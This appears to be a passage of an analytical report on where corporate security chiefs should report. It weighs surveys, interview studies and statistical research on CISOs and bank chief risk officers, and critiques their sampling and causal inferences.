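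The disagreement over what the CEO hears comes down to two quantities: how many problems the CISO notices, and how many of them get past the CIO. Suppose a company has N = 100 serious security problems. (The company and its numbers are invented.) A CISO inside IT notices a share k_in of them, and the CIO passes on a share f of what the CISO notices, so the CEO hears of N × k_in × f problems. A CISO outside IT notices a share k_out and reports all of them, so the CEO hears of N × k_out. Separation therefore informs the CEO better only if

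k_out > k_in × f

Suppose a CISO inside IT notices 90 of every 100 problems (k_in = 0.9) and the CIO lets 60% of those reach the CEO (f = 0.6). The CEO then hears of 54. If the CISO moves outside IT but keeps good access to its systems and staff, k_out might be 0.7, and the CEO hears of 70. If IT stops inviting the CISO to its meetings, k_out might fall to 0.45, and the CEO hears of only 45, even though nobody is suppressing anything. The break-even point is a k_out of 0.54, so when the CIO suppresses 40% of the problems, the move leaves the CEO worse informed only if the CISO notices over 40% fewer problems than before.

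The company can also change these numbers without moving anyone. If a right to report to the board raised f from 0.6 to 0.9, the inside officer would get 81 problems through, more than either outside officer. But a CISO whose pay still depends on the CIO might not use that right often.

Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, model shareholders who can check on a manager with internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, or with external auditors, who cost money but do not collude. The best contract can involve sending in the external auditors at random. For security, this would mean leaving the CISO in IT and having outsiders make occasional surprise checks. They also find that a manager who faces harsher punishment may offer the auditor a larger bribe. Likewise, a board that threatens to fire the CIO over security failures gives the CIO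 more reason to keep the CISO quiet.

### What the example leaves out

The example counts the problems that the CEO hears about, but a company is safer only if someone fixes them. Suppose the CIO's staff quietly fix 60 of the 90 problems that the inside officer notices, including some that the CIO never mentions to the CEO. If the outside officer reports 70 problems and the CEO gets IT to fix 80% of them, only 56 are fixed. The CEO then knows about more problems, but the company has more unfixed ones. The example also treats all problems as equal, while a CIO has most reason to hide the expensive and embarrassing ones. The 36 problems that the CEO never hears about could therefore be worse than the 54 that the CEO does hear about.

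The argument for taking security out of the IT department also assumes that the CEO wants to hear about security problems. An article on The Digital Transformation People, a website for technology managers, argues that a CIO who neglects security is probably the "tip of the iceberg", passing on pressure from the business units, so a CISO who moves out of IT will find similar problems elsewhere. A CEO who has promised a launch date may also ignore a warning, and the CEO of a company that builds frontier AI could face this pressure before any release. Burch and colleagues note that the CEO and the board are agents too.

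Some evidence suggests that executives outside IT can be slower to share bad news. Gao studied how quickly US companies told the stock market regulator about data breaches between 2008 and 2020. Companies that paid IT executives more tended to report faster, while those that paid other executives more tended to report more slowly. This seems to count against the view that the CIO is the main obstacle to openness. But Gao suggests that executives outside IT may be slower because they have more to consider, and CEOs' pay, examined separately, had almost no link with speed. The study also covers disclosure to a regulator, which is different from listening to a CISO.

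### What evidence would favour each side

A company could estimate the shares in the example by hiring outside testers to look for serious flaws, then checking how many of those flaws the CISO had already recorded and how many of the recorded ones the CEO had heard about. If the CISO knew of most of the flaws and the CEO had heard of few, that would favour separation, particularly if the CISO's draft reports mentioned flaws that the CIO's versions left out. If the CEO had heard of nearly everything the CISO knew, moving security out of IT would achieve little. The testers would probably miss the best-hidden flaws, which the CISO is also likely to miss, so the company would probably overestimate the share of flaws its CISO notices.

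The company could repeat the test after moving security out of IT. If the CISO knew about a much smaller share of the flaws, or if repairs took longer, the results would support keeping security in IT, even if the CEO was hearing more than before. If the share of flaws reaching the CEO changed a great deal whenever a new CIO arrived, while the reporting line stayed the same, that would support the view that trust matters more than the reporting line.

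## Surveys and interviews on where security chiefs report

Most CISOs still work in the IT department. IANS and Artico Search, a recruiting firm, surveyed 662 CISOs between April and November 2025, and found that 64% reported to an IT executive and 36% to a business leader such as the CEO, the COO or the general counsel (Hildreth, 2026, *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever*). According to CSO Online, 11% of all the CISOs surveyed reported to the CEO, as many supporters of separating security from IT recommend, and 5% each reported to the CFO, the CRO and the legal counsel.

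The share of CISOs who report to the CEO may have grown. In 2017 the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, found that 50% of CISOs reported to the CIO and 4% to the CEO. But Ponemon and IANS surveyed different people, which could easily account for the seven-point difference in the CEO figures. The IT figures are even harder to compare, because only IANS's 64% includes CISOs who report to a CTO.

*The state of the chief information security officer role* (Sutherland, 2024) cites an earlier IANS report in which 74% of CISOs reported to a CIO or CTO. That report seems to have concentrated on very large companies, where CISOs are more likely to be in IT, so its figure does not settle what the trend is either.

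### Higher titles, often with the same boss

CISOs' titles have changed more clearly than their reporting lines. The share of CISOs with an executive-level title, such as senior vice president, rose from 33% in 2023 to 47% in 2025 at companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue, and from 34% to 55% at large listed companies, according to Hunt Scanlon's *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* (2026).

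Many CISOs with executive titles still report within IT, so their rank has not made them independent of the CIO. At large companies, only 44% of executive-level CISOs reported to someone outside IT. At smaller companies 64% did, but the title can mean less there. IANS and Artico think that some small companies give executive titles because the management team is tiny, or to make up for low pay.

Higher-ranked CISOs do seem to have more access to other executives. Hunt Scanlon reports that executive-level CISOs are at least twice as likely as director-level ones to meet one-on-one with the CEO or COO every month. This doesn't prove that the title led to the meetings, since a company that takes security seriously may offer both. Of all the CISOs, 91% met the CIO or CTO at least monthly, while meetings with the CEO were more often quarterly or occasional.

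Far more CISOs have contact with the board than report to the CEO. Hitch Partners, another recruiting firm, surveyed more than 625 security leaders for its *2026 Global CISO Leadership Report* (2026). In that survey, 63% of CISOs at public companies and 39% at private ones reported to the board quarterly, and only 9% and 15%, respectively, did not report to it at all. Many CISOs who report to a CIO must therefore speak to directors regularly, as JPMorgan Chase's does.

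Splunk, a security software company, surveyed 500 security chiefs and 100 board members for its report *The path to digital resilience starts with your board* (2025). Of the security chiefs, 21% said that someone had pressured them not to report a compliance problem. The pressure could have come from a CIO, a CEO or a director, so the figure isn't evidence for either reporting line. Security chiefs may also overestimate how well they get on with their boards. When asked about agreeing on security goals, 61% of them rated the relationship very good or excellent, compared with 43% of board members.

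### Why Splunk found so many CISOs under the CEO

Splunk's *The CISO Report*, a survey of 350 security leaders published in 2023, found that 47% of CISOs reported to the CEO and 40% to the CIO. The share reporting to the CEO was 84% in healthcare, 63% in communications and media, 44% in manufacturing and 34% in financial services. Even the share in financial services is about three times the 11% that IANS found across all industries.

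The 84% figure for healthcare is the easiest to discount because it represents about 21 of only 25 or so people, 7% of the sample. If four had answered differently, it would have moved by 16 points. The 34% for financial services is much less sensitive to a few answers because that group had about 105 people, 30% of the sample. The overall 47% is based on all 350 respondents, so it needs an explanation other than small sample size.

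Geography explains a little of the gap between the IANS and Splunk results. IANS's respondents were North American, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISO Role Reaches “Inflexion Point” With Executive-Level Titles*. Splunk also surveyed Western Europe, where 54% reported to the CEO, and the Asia-Pacific region, where 48% did. Splunk's figure for North America alone was 41%, which reduces the gap from 36 points to 30.

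Company size probably matters more. Hitch Partners found that 32% of CISOs reported to the CEO at companies with fewer than 500 employees, but only 3% did at companies with more than 10,000. The share reporting to the CIO rose from 7% to 47% between the same two groups. A small company may have no CIO, and the CEO of a very large one has little time for another direct report. Splunk broke down its sample by region and industry but not by company size, so the sample may have included many small companies. But size cannot explain the whole gap. Even if all of Splunk's North American respondents had worked at companies with fewer than 500 employees, only 32% would have reported to the CEO at Hitch Partners' rate, compared with the 41% Splunk found.

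Respondents' titles have a similar effect, because a survey that reaches mainly executives will find fewer CISOs who report to IT. TechTarget reports that in the IANS survey, executive-level CISOs were twice as likely as vice presidents, and three times as likely as directors, to report to a business leader. Splunk sought CISOs, chief security officers and equivalent executives, whereas 54% of the IANS respondents were vice presidents or directors.

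The IANS figures also show that job titles alone can explain only part of the gap. Executives made up 46% of that sample, and 11% of the whole sample reported to the CEO. Even if every CISO under the CEO had an executive title, only about 24% of executives (11 ÷ 46) would report to the CEO, roughly half the share Splunk found. A sample of executives who mostly worked at small companies could come closer to Splunk's figure.

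The surveys' questions may explain the rest of the gap. Splunk's published results account for every respondent but list nobody as reporting to a CTO or a general counsel. Hitch Partners found that about 30% of CISOs reported to a CTO or a senior engineering leader. Either Splunk's sample by chance had no such people, or those it had picked the closest option, which for some may have been the CEO.

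People can also disagree about what counts as reporting to someone. In January 2025, Splunk announced that 82% of CISOs reported directly to the CEO. ITPro's *CISOs are gaining more influence in the boardroom, and it's about time* repeated the figure, calling it a "huge increase" from 47% in 2023. On 21 February, Splunk corrected its claim to say that 82% of CISOs *interacted* directly with the CEO. It also withdrew the comparison with 2023, according to a note on the press release (Splunk, 2025). Almost any senior manager could claim to interact with the CEO, so the 82% figure doesn't show who sets the CISO's goals and pay.

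The next edition, Splunk's *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era* (2026), reports what 650 CISOs said about "joint accountability" with other executives. One CISO it quotes, Stephen Davis of the manufacturer Hubbell, has a dotted line to the CEO and the CFO. Someone in that position could reasonably say in one survey that he reports to the CEO and in another that he doesn't.

Survey results on AI also seem to conflict. In the same Splunk survey, 96% of CISOs said they were responsible for AI governance and risk management. But Hitch Partners found that the CISO led AI security at only about a fifth of companies, and that most companies had no leader for it and no plan to appoint one. Both results may be accurate, because a CISO can be responsible for some of the rules on AI without leading AI security.

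The word "security" in a survey can mislead, because it may cover physical security as well as IT. Karanja and Rosso reproduce a 2015 table, based partly on a trade magazine's survey, as evidence of where IT security reports. In it, 24% of security departments in finance report to the facilities department and 14% to human resources, and the CIO hardly appears in any industry, so these departments probably look after guards and buildings, at least in part.

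For North American companies, the IANS survey is a better guide than Splunk's, though the Hitch Partners survey shows how much variation the IANS average hides. All four firms benefit if companies think the CISO role is becoming more important, because Artico and Hitch Partners recruit CISOs, IANS advises them and Splunk sells them software. Hitch Partners also thanks the security community for rallying people to take part, which helps get many responses but is a poor way to get a representative sample.

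### Do new posts start near the top and sink?

A one-time survey cannot show how a post's reporting line changes after a company creates it. Karanja and Rosso came closer by comparing new posts with existing ones. They searched a news database for company press releases from 2010 to 2014 announcing a new CISO, and checked the reporting lines against company reports and organisation charts. They found 55 hires, 23 at public companies and 32 at private ones. The yearly number rose from 4 in 2010 to 19 in 2014. People from outside the company filled 44 of the posts.

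| Type of post | Reported to CEO | Reported to CIO | Another executive | Not stated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 20 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 35 |
| Replacement | 6 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| Unknown | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 16 | 9 | 3 | 55 |

Among CISOs who reported to either the CEO or the CIO, 77% of those in new posts reported to the CEO, compared with 38% of replacements. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the researchers calculate p = 0.011, so a split this uneven would occur about once in 90 samples if the type of post made no difference. The three hires with no stated boss were all in new posts. If all three had reported to the CIO, the split between CEO and CIO for new posts would have been 20 to 9, still far from the 6 to 10 for replacements.

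The idea that new posts start near the top and later move into IT has some support. Steve Martano, a recruiter at Artico, told Hunt Scanlon that a CISO may report to the CEO temporarily after a breach or during a big merger. But Karanja and Rosso did not follow any company over time. To show that posts move this way, they would have needed to find CISOs who reported to the CIO but had replaced someone who reported to the CEO.

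In their own explanation, a company that wants to give security more weight can easily put a new post under the CEO, but moving an existing one means taking staff and budget from a CIO who may object. Older posts therefore stay where earlier managers put them, and the explanation does not require any post to have moved down the hierarchy.

Press releases may also have distorted the sample. A company is more likely to announce a CISO who joins the CEO's team than one who joins the IT department three levels down. This would help explain why 49% of the CISOs in the sample reported to the CEO, while Ponemon found 4% just three years after the sample period ended. Reporting lines across the economy could hardly have changed that much in three years.

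A general preference for announcing senior hires would raise the share of security chiefs reporting to the CEO among both new posts and replacements. Announcement habits could explain the difference between the two groups only if companies were more selective about announcing new posts than replacements, which is possible. A company that has just had a breach wants customers to know it has created a powerful new post, while a company that adds a security manager to IT may see nothing to announce. A company replacing a well-known CISO may put out a release whoever the new CISO reports to, because outsiders will notice the departure.

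Company size could produce the same pattern even if the announcements were unbiased. Companies that hired their first CISO between 2010 and 2014 may have been smaller than those that already had one, and CISOs most often report to the CEO at small companies. Some of these posts may have moved under a CIO later, but because the company grew, not because its interest in security faded. Karanja and Rosso did not adjust for size, which would have been difficult with only 42 hires in the main comparison.

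The hiring data therefore provide good evidence that announced new posts were placed higher in the hierarchy, but very little that posts move down it over time. IANS's more recent figures show titles rising and reporting lines moving slowly out of IT, which suggests, if anything, that posts are moving up.

### The claim about downtime and losses

Some supporters of separating the CISO from the CIO say that a survey has shown the benefit. In the dispute over Target's CISO, the CSO column cited 14% more downtime and 46% higher losses when the CISO reported to the CIO. The columnist added that losses were lower under almost any other senior executive, and concluded that leaving the CIO's office "does improve the organization's security", which the survey cannot support.

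The figures come from an online survey that PwC ran with the magazines CIO and CSO in February and March 2013. According to PwC's *Defending yesterday*, PwC and the magazines invited clients and readers by email, and more than 9,600 executives in 115 countries responded. PwC gives a margin of error below 1%. That would be right for a random sample, but these executives chose to respond, so even with a sample this large, their companies may still differ from those that didn't reply.

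The answers were also hard to check. Respondents ranged from CEOs to IT directors, and 18% of them did not know how many security incidents their organisation had suffered in the past year, so they probably did not know what those incidents cost either. A CISO in the IT department may also see outage records that a CISO elsewhere never gets, and may therefore report more downtime even if no more occurred.

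Company size is a bigger problem, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a company with fewer than 500 employees loses $100,000 a year to attacks and one with more than 10,000 loses $1 million, whoever the CISO's boss is. (The losses are invented.) Take 100 companies of each size and apply Hitch Partners' percentages. The CISO reports to the CEO at 32 small companies and 3 large ones, and to the CIO at 7 small companies and 47 large ones. The average losses are then

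CEO: (32 × $100,000 + 3 × $1,000,000) ÷ 35 ≈ $177,000

CIO: (7 × $100,000 + 47 × $1,000,000) ÷ 54 ≈ $883,000

Losses look five times as high when the security chief reports to the CIO, although the reporting line has no effect on them. The pattern in 2013 may have been weaker, but even a much weaker one would be enough to produce a 46% difference.

Some of the bias runs in the other direction, because some companies move the CISO under the CEO after a breach, as Equifax later did. These companies make the group whose CISOs report to the CEO look worse, so the PwC data could partly hide a real benefit from separation. The raw comparison can't distinguish this effect from the effect of size.

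People could misread a related result in PwC's own report in the same way. The 17% of respondents it labels "leaders" lost an average of $421 per incident, compared with $531 for all respondents. To count as a leader, an organisation needed a CISO who reported to the CEO, CFO, COO, CRO or legal counsel, but also a security strategy, a review of its defences within the past year, and an exact understanding of what kinds of incident it had suffered. Any of these could explain the lower cost. Leaders also detected more incidents, and recording thousands of trivial ones lowers a company's average cost per incident even if its total losses are no smaller.

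### What CISOs say in interviews

Interviews can show how a reporting line affects a CISO's daily work, which surveys of job titles and losses miss. The older studies mostly describe CISOs inside IT. Johnson and Goetz (2007) drew on fieldwork and workshops with executives at large companies, over thirty of them of Fortune 500 size, and found that most CISOs reported directly or indirectly to the CIO. Kayworth and Whitten (2010) interviewed 21 security executives at 11 organisations. According to Karanja and Rosso, all 11 had put security in the corporate IT department, with the CISO no more than two levels from the CIO. The study can therefore show how CISOs manage in IT, but it includes no CISOs outside IT for comparison.

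These CISOs needed to be able to explain security in terms that business managers understood, but employers did not always look for this ability. In an earlier study, Whitten (2008) interviewed seven security executives and read 33 job advertisements for CISOs. The interviews and advertisements contained a good deal about writing policies, dealing with suppliers and planning for disasters, but little about business strategy. Whitten concluded that many of the employers did not see why a CISO should help to shape strategy. If so, a CISO who reported to the CEO could have had as little say in important decisions as one lower in the company, because the company had wanted a technician.

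Ashenden and Sasse (2013) looked more closely at power in the interviews with five CISOs at global organisations mentioned earlier. The CISOs seemed to lack power, were unsure what their role was, and had trouble getting through to ordinary employees. A more senior boss might have helped with the lack of power, but it is harder to see how one would have helped a CISO explain to a sales team why it should stop sharing passwords. Five interviews are also too few to show how common these problems are.

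More recent interviews suggest that CISOs have become more visible but not always more powerful. For its 2023 report, Splunk interviewed 20 security leaders in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom by telephone for an hour each. A CISO at a finance company said that IT staff never challenged the security team's requests but "mutter obscenities under their breaths as they walk away". This CISO had enough authority to get the staff to agree, but their lack of goodwill might have kept them from reporting problems early.

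The research firm Oxford Economics interviewed eight CISOs and board members for Splunk's 2025 report. Two of the CISOs quoted describe their standing differently. Bruce Foreman of UMass Memorial Health, a hospital group, recalled that CISOs used to struggle to get the board to listen to them and said that nobody now disputes that they should report to it. Christopher Kennedy of Group 1001 thought that companies still see the CISO as a "tech whizzbang role" unless the CISO argues for a better place in the hierarchy. Both can be right, since directors may listen to a CISO every quarter and still see security as a technical problem for someone else to solve.

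Splunk chose which remarks to print and sells products to people like those it quotes, so the quotations are better as illustrations than as findings. Most of these studies also rely on security chiefs to judge their own influence. Bongiovanni and colleagues provide a useful check because they also interviewed executives and directors, who often relied on a single specialist. A CISO can therefore have little formal power and still be the board's only source of information about security.

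## Statistical studies of security chiefs and bank risk chiefs

Surveys show where CISOs report, but not whether companies do better as a result. Researchers can test this by following many companies over several years and adjusting for differences such as size and industry. The closest such study is the third essay in Gao's dissertation, which covers companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies, from 2016 to 2020. It finds an advantage for companies whose CISOs report outside IT, but the advantage is in operating income, and very few of the companies had such a CISO. Banks' chief risk officers (CROs) make a useful comparison because researchers can measure banks' losses more easily than companies' security.

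### Talk about security and next quarter's income

Gao used TheOfficialBoard, a database of organisation charts, to find executives' titles and who they reported to. A keyword search found 6,213 different technology-related titles, which Gao sorted by hand. When only one person had a title, Gao looked up that person's duties on LinkedIn or the company's website. Gao divided CISOs into those who reported to the head of IT, usually a CIO or CTO, and those who reported to anyone else, such as the CEO or CFO.

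Gao studied how a company's income changes when its executives talk more about security, rather than only comparing the two groups' incomes. Gao counted the security-related words in the executives' presentation on an earnings call, the quarterly call with investors and analysts, and compared the count with the industry median. Income can be expected to fall after more of this talk because security tools cost money, extra login steps slow employees down, and executives often bring up security soon after a breach. Gao predicted a smaller drop if the CISO's boss was outside IT, partly because of the more balanced budget mentioned earlier, and partly because such a boss would think about lawyers, regulators and customers after a breach as well as the technical repair.

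In simplified form, the model for companies outside the IT industry is

next quarter's income = a × talk + b × talk × outside + c × talk × none + other factors

"Outside" is 1 if the CISO reports outside IT, and "none" is 1 if the database lists no CISO; each is otherwise 0. The other factors include the company's size, age and debt. They also include a constant for each company, so the model mostly compares a company with itself in other quarters. Using 11,979 company-quarters, Gao estimated a at −1.526, b at +1.789 and c at +1.330. Adding the terms gives the slope for each group.

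| CISO's position | Share of company-quarters | Slope (income against talk) | Change in income if executives mention security once instead of never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the head of IT | 2.9% | −1.526 | about −65% |
| Outside IT | 1.8% | +0.263 | about +20% |
| No CISO listed | about 95% | −0.196 | about −13% |

The last column assumes that both measures are logarithms. Gao describes the word count as a plain total, but its highest value, 4.205, is the logarithm of 67, which fits a company that used 66 security words in an industry where the typical company used none. Gao interprets the average slope for all companies, −0.235, as 23.5% less income for 1% more security words. If both measures are logarithms, the slope means about 0.2% less income.

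### About a dozen companies

The estimate for CISOs outside IT comes from roughly 230 company-quarters, about as many as a dozen companies would produce in five years. The group under the head of IT is equivalent to about 19 companies over the same period. With so few companies, one company's bad year can change the result a great deal. The 65% drop in the table suggests that something like this happened, because one mention of security, or anything a CISO's boss does in three months, seems unlikely to cost a company most of its income.

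The estimate of 1.789 has a standard error of 0.901, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 3.55, so the benefit of reporting outside IT could be very large or close to zero. Gao got similar results after allowing each industry its own trend (2.014) and after removing more technology companies (about 1.79). These checks make it less likely that the result depends on one choice of method, but they use almost the same companies.

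A more direct comparison gives a weaker result. When executives talked about security as much as was typical for their industry, companies with the CISO outside IT had higher income than those with the CISO under IT, but the difference (0.788, standard error 0.523) was not statistically significant.

Another difficulty is that companies with no listed CISO have an offset of 1.330 (significant only at the looser 10% level), which is not much smaller than the 1.789 for CISOs outside IT, given the standard errors. If a boss outside IT protects income by managing the CISO well, companies with no CISO should not get most of the same protection. Perhaps companies with the CISO under IT are the unusual group, for reasons unrelated to reporting lines. The "no CISO" group is also probably a mixture, since it is unlikely that 95% of these companies had nobody in charge of security. Many must have had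 a CISO whom the database left out.

Even a precise estimate would not show that having the CISO report outside IT makes a company more secure, because the study measures income, not breaches. A CFO who cuts the CISO's budget raises income next quarter and may cause a breach three years later. Gao expects a boss outside IT to choose security measures that disrupt work less, some of which may also protect less. A shareholder and a customer whose data the company holds could therefore judge the same result differently.

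Gao also ran the model on companies in the IT industry, using 3,188 company-quarters. The estimate was 0.752, with a standard error of 1.136, which is not significant. These results don't support Gao's conclusion that the benefit is specific to companies outside the IT industry, because the estimates for the two groups differ by about 1.04, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.45. The benefit could be the same in both kinds of company, or absent from both.

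### Chief digital officers did better under IT

Gao's results for chief digital officers point the other way. This part of the study relates talk about digital technology to the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets, a sign of how much growth investors expect. When the chief digital officer reported to the head of IT, more talk went with a higher ratio (a slope of 0.459). When the officer reported outside IT, the slope was 0.558 lower (standard error 0.275), which made it negative.

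This fits Gao's expectation that a chief digital officer outside IT would have trouble getting IT's cooperation and data. A CISO also needs IT's cooperation but has to criticise its work, so whom the officer should report to may depend on what the officer does. Earlier research on CIOs, which Gao reviews, similarly found that companies competing on low costs did better when the CIO reported to the CFO, while those competing by offering something distinctive did better when the CIO reported to the CEO.

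The contrast between the two officers is not clear-cut, because the significant results concern different outcomes. The CISO result concerns income, but the chief digital officer's reporting line made no significant difference to income (−0.759, with a standard error of 0.596). Gao did not test whether the CISO's reporting line affected market value, having predicted that talk about security would not affect it. The group of chief digital officers under IT is also very small, at 1.5% of company-quarters, equivalent to about ten companies.

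### Counting breaches

Some researchers have used breaches as the outcome instead. Kwon, Ulmer and Wang (2013) found fewer reported breaches at companies with an IT executive in top management, and Haislip and co-authors found fewer at companies whose executives had IT expertise. These results support having someone in top management who understands technology. But that person may well be the CIO, so the results don't support taking security away from the CIO and could even be evidence against it.

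Studies of whether CISOs reduce breaches must also account for reverse causation, because a breach may lead a company to appoint a CISO, as happened at Target. This can make CISOs look useless or harmful, since the companies that hackers attack most are also the most likely to appoint one.

A before-and-after comparison can have the opposite fault. Suppose, for illustration, that every company has a 10% chance of a breach each year, whoever is in charge of security, and that companies appoint a CISO only in the year after a breach. All of the companies that appoint one had a breach the year before, but only 10% have one in the year of the appointment. The new CISOs would seem to have prevented 90% of breaches, even though they had prevented none.

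Researchers can limit a study to breaches that come after a CISO's appointment, compare each company with itself over time, or find companies that appointed a CISO for some outside reason. Gao used the first two methods in the income study. Neither can isolate the CISO's effect if a company changes several things at once, such as its CISO, budget and software, as Equifax did after 2017.

Detection bias is harder to remove. Researchers cannot count successful attacks, only the ones they hear about:

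known breaches = successful attacks × share detected × share disclosed

If a CISO's new position brings better monitoring, the number of known breaches can rise even as the company becomes more secure. Consider two hypothetical companies that disclose every successful attack they detect. The first suffers ten attacks and detects 30% of them, so it reports three. The second has a better security team, suffers five and detects 80%, so it reports four and appears less secure than the first, although it is safer.

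This makes it hard to interpret Steinbart and colleagues (2018), the one earlier study Gao found on CISOs' reporting lines and security. According to Gao, companies in that study whose CISO reported outside IT had fewer security-related weaknesses in their internal controls, and detected and stopped more attacks. Having fewer weaknesses is a good sign if the auditors looked equally hard at every company. These companies may have stopped more attacks because their defences were better or because they were attacked more often.

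The executives under study can also affect disclosure. Gao found that companies reported breaches to the stock market regulator more slowly if their directors had ties to other companies that had already suffered a breach. Gao suggests that experienced directors take longer to investigate. A researcher who counted only recent reports to the regulator could therefore conclude that a company was safe when its board was still investigating a breach. Counting breaches that outsiders discover, for example when criminals offer the stolen data for sale, would avoid some of this bias.

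### Innovation and share prices

Two other outcomes avoid detection bias but are weaker evidence about security. One is innovation, which Gao, Wattal and Thatcher study in *Chief Information Security Officers on Top Management Teams*, an article that grew out of the dissertation's first essay. In the essay, S&P 1500 companies with a CISO in top management were more innovative on average. The link was stronger when the CISO had worked in the same industry before, or had a degree in business or IT. CISOs with experience in other industries were linked to more innovation only if the company's industry was fairly stable.

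These findings count against the common complaint that security chiefs mainly hinder new products. But they concern whether a CISO is in top management, not whom the CISO reports to. Gao also found that companies were more likely to put a CISO in top management when others in their industry had done so or had suffered breaches. Companies that watch their competitors closely may also be quick to copy their technology, which would make them look innovative regardless of what their CISOs did.

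Ford and co-authors looked at share prices after 37 CISO appointments. Share prices respond quickly, and investors have money at stake, but 37 appointments are too few to detect anything but a large reaction. If a typical share moves by about 2% a day for unrelated reasons, the average over 37 companies has a standard error of 2% ÷ √37, or about 0.33%. The average reaction would have to be around 0.65% to stand out from chance. At a company worth $50 billion, that is $325 million, and few investors would think one new executive was worth so much. An appointment can also alert investors to a security problem they did not know about, so a fall in the price would not show that they disliked the CISO.

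### Bank risk officers in the 2007–08 crisis

Researchers know more about bank CROs than about security chiefs because banks' mistakes are harder to hide. Bad loans eventually appear in a bank's accounts, and US bank holding companies file detailed financial reports with the Federal Reserve. The financial crisis also hit all the banks at about the same time. Researchers can therefore record whom each CRO reported to in 2006 and see how the bank did afterwards, knowing that the losses came too late to have caused the reporting line.

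*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examines how the role of the chief risk officer (CRO) related to the performance of US banks from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board had share returns 24.1 percentage points higher than other banks, after adjustments for size, capital, lending and governance. Banks whose CRO reported to the CEO had returns 27.8 points lower. Return on equity, a measure of profit, showed the same pattern. Whether the CRO sat on the bank's executive board made no significant difference.

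This is the most direct evidence that reporting to the board is better than reporting to the CEO, and it fits the paper's argument that a CEO wants growth while a CRO wants to limit the risks taken to get it. It is also evidence against the idea that moving an officer's reporting line up to the CEO is always an improvement. All six CROs who reported to the CEO had high rank, since they also sat on the executive board, but their banks still did worse than banks with neither reporting line.

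But there were only six of them, and only seven CROs who reported to the board. Aebi and colleagues started with 372 banks, but could find the reporting line for just 85, mostly large ones, because smaller banks rarely published it. The main model uses 16 variables to explain the returns of those 85 banks. A reporting line could plausibly matter, but the estimated effects are probably too large. The average bank in this group lost 26% of its share value, and the estimates imply that an otherwise average bank would have lost about 2% if its CRO reported to the board and 54% if its CRO reported to the CEO.

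Cautious banks may also have been more likely to have the CRO report to the board, so their caution, rather than the reporting line, could have protected them. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out such hidden differences and had no valid instrument, meaning something that changes the reporting line but affects returns in no other way. When they repeated the analysis for the 75 banks that already existed in 1998, adjusting for each bank's performance in that year's financial crisis, the estimates became slightly larger (+29.4 and −31.5 points). This is some evidence against the explanation that banks whose CRO reported to the board had always been more careful.

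Their other results suggest that access to a board is not enough. In the full sample, banks with more independent directors, and with more directors from banking or insurance, did worse in the crisis. The authors think these boards may have pushed banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. If so, a CRO could have had direct access to a board that did not want to hear warnings. A separate risk committee was also associated with returns 30.7 points lower, but each meeting it held per year was associated with returns 4.8 points higher. On these estimates, a committee had to meet about seven times a year for its bank to do better than one with no committee, and the average committee met about four times.

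### Rank, pay and the worst days

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, draw on more evidence, from 72 US bank holding companies that held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They combined six facts about each bank into an index of risk management strength. Four concern the chief risk officer (CRO): whether the bank had one, whether the CRO was an executive officer, whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compared with the CEO's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with experience in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average. The index leaves out whom the CRO reported to, so it measures the CRO's rank and the board's attention to risk more than the CRO's independence.

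Their main outcome is tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. This measure suits a risk officer's job, which is to prevent very large losses rather than all risk. Banks whose index was one standard deviation higher before the crisis had 10.64% lower tail risk during it. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, a similar difference in the index was associated with 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk, depending on the model. The average fall on the worst days was 4.7%, so a bank with the higher index would have an average fall of about 4.1% to 4.4%. These effects are modest and much more plausible than a 50-point difference in share returns.

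Banks with a high index seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities that set off the crisis, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the possibility that the very largest banks held disproportionately many. The difference in tail risk remained when they made the same allowance.

In contrast with the way companies appoint CISOs, banks in the study do not seem to have strengthened risk management in response to large losses. Those that suffered most in the 1998 crisis did not raise their index the most afterwards, and their index stayed lower than other banks' from 1999 to 2009. Ellul and Yerramilli think this fits a fairly fixed culture, in which a cautious bank both takes less risk and gives its CRO more power. The link with tail risk held when they compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the part of the culture that never changes.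 But a bank could still become more cautious, promote its CRO and cut its risks all at once. After further tests, they concluded that such changes probably did not explain the whole result, though they accept that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

They also cite a mortgage study that found lower default rates at lenders where the risk manager earned a larger share of the top five executives' pay. Pay may be a better sign of power than a title. The share of banks with a CRO rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% in 2008, but even in 2009 the CRO was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5% of them.

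### When a new risk officer changes little

Appointing a CRO may even increase risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung, 2017) reports that many banks appointed CROs around the turn of the century and then greatly expanded their holdings of new and untested derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or an interest rate). It gives two reasons. CROs wanted to maximise the return for each unit of risk, which made derivatives attractive. Other managers may also have felt free to take more risk once their bank had a CRO, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

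According to a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell thinks that CROs came to see a bank's safety margin as a waste of shareholders' money and used derivatives to bring risk up to the permitted limit. A University of Toronto article compares this to giving a pyromaniac the fire warden's job, which is too harsh because CROs did not set out to cause losses and banks also use derivatives to protect themselves. But the study does show that overseers can share the goals of the people they oversee. A CISO whose bonus depends on the company's share price could similarly come to see security spending as something to minimize.

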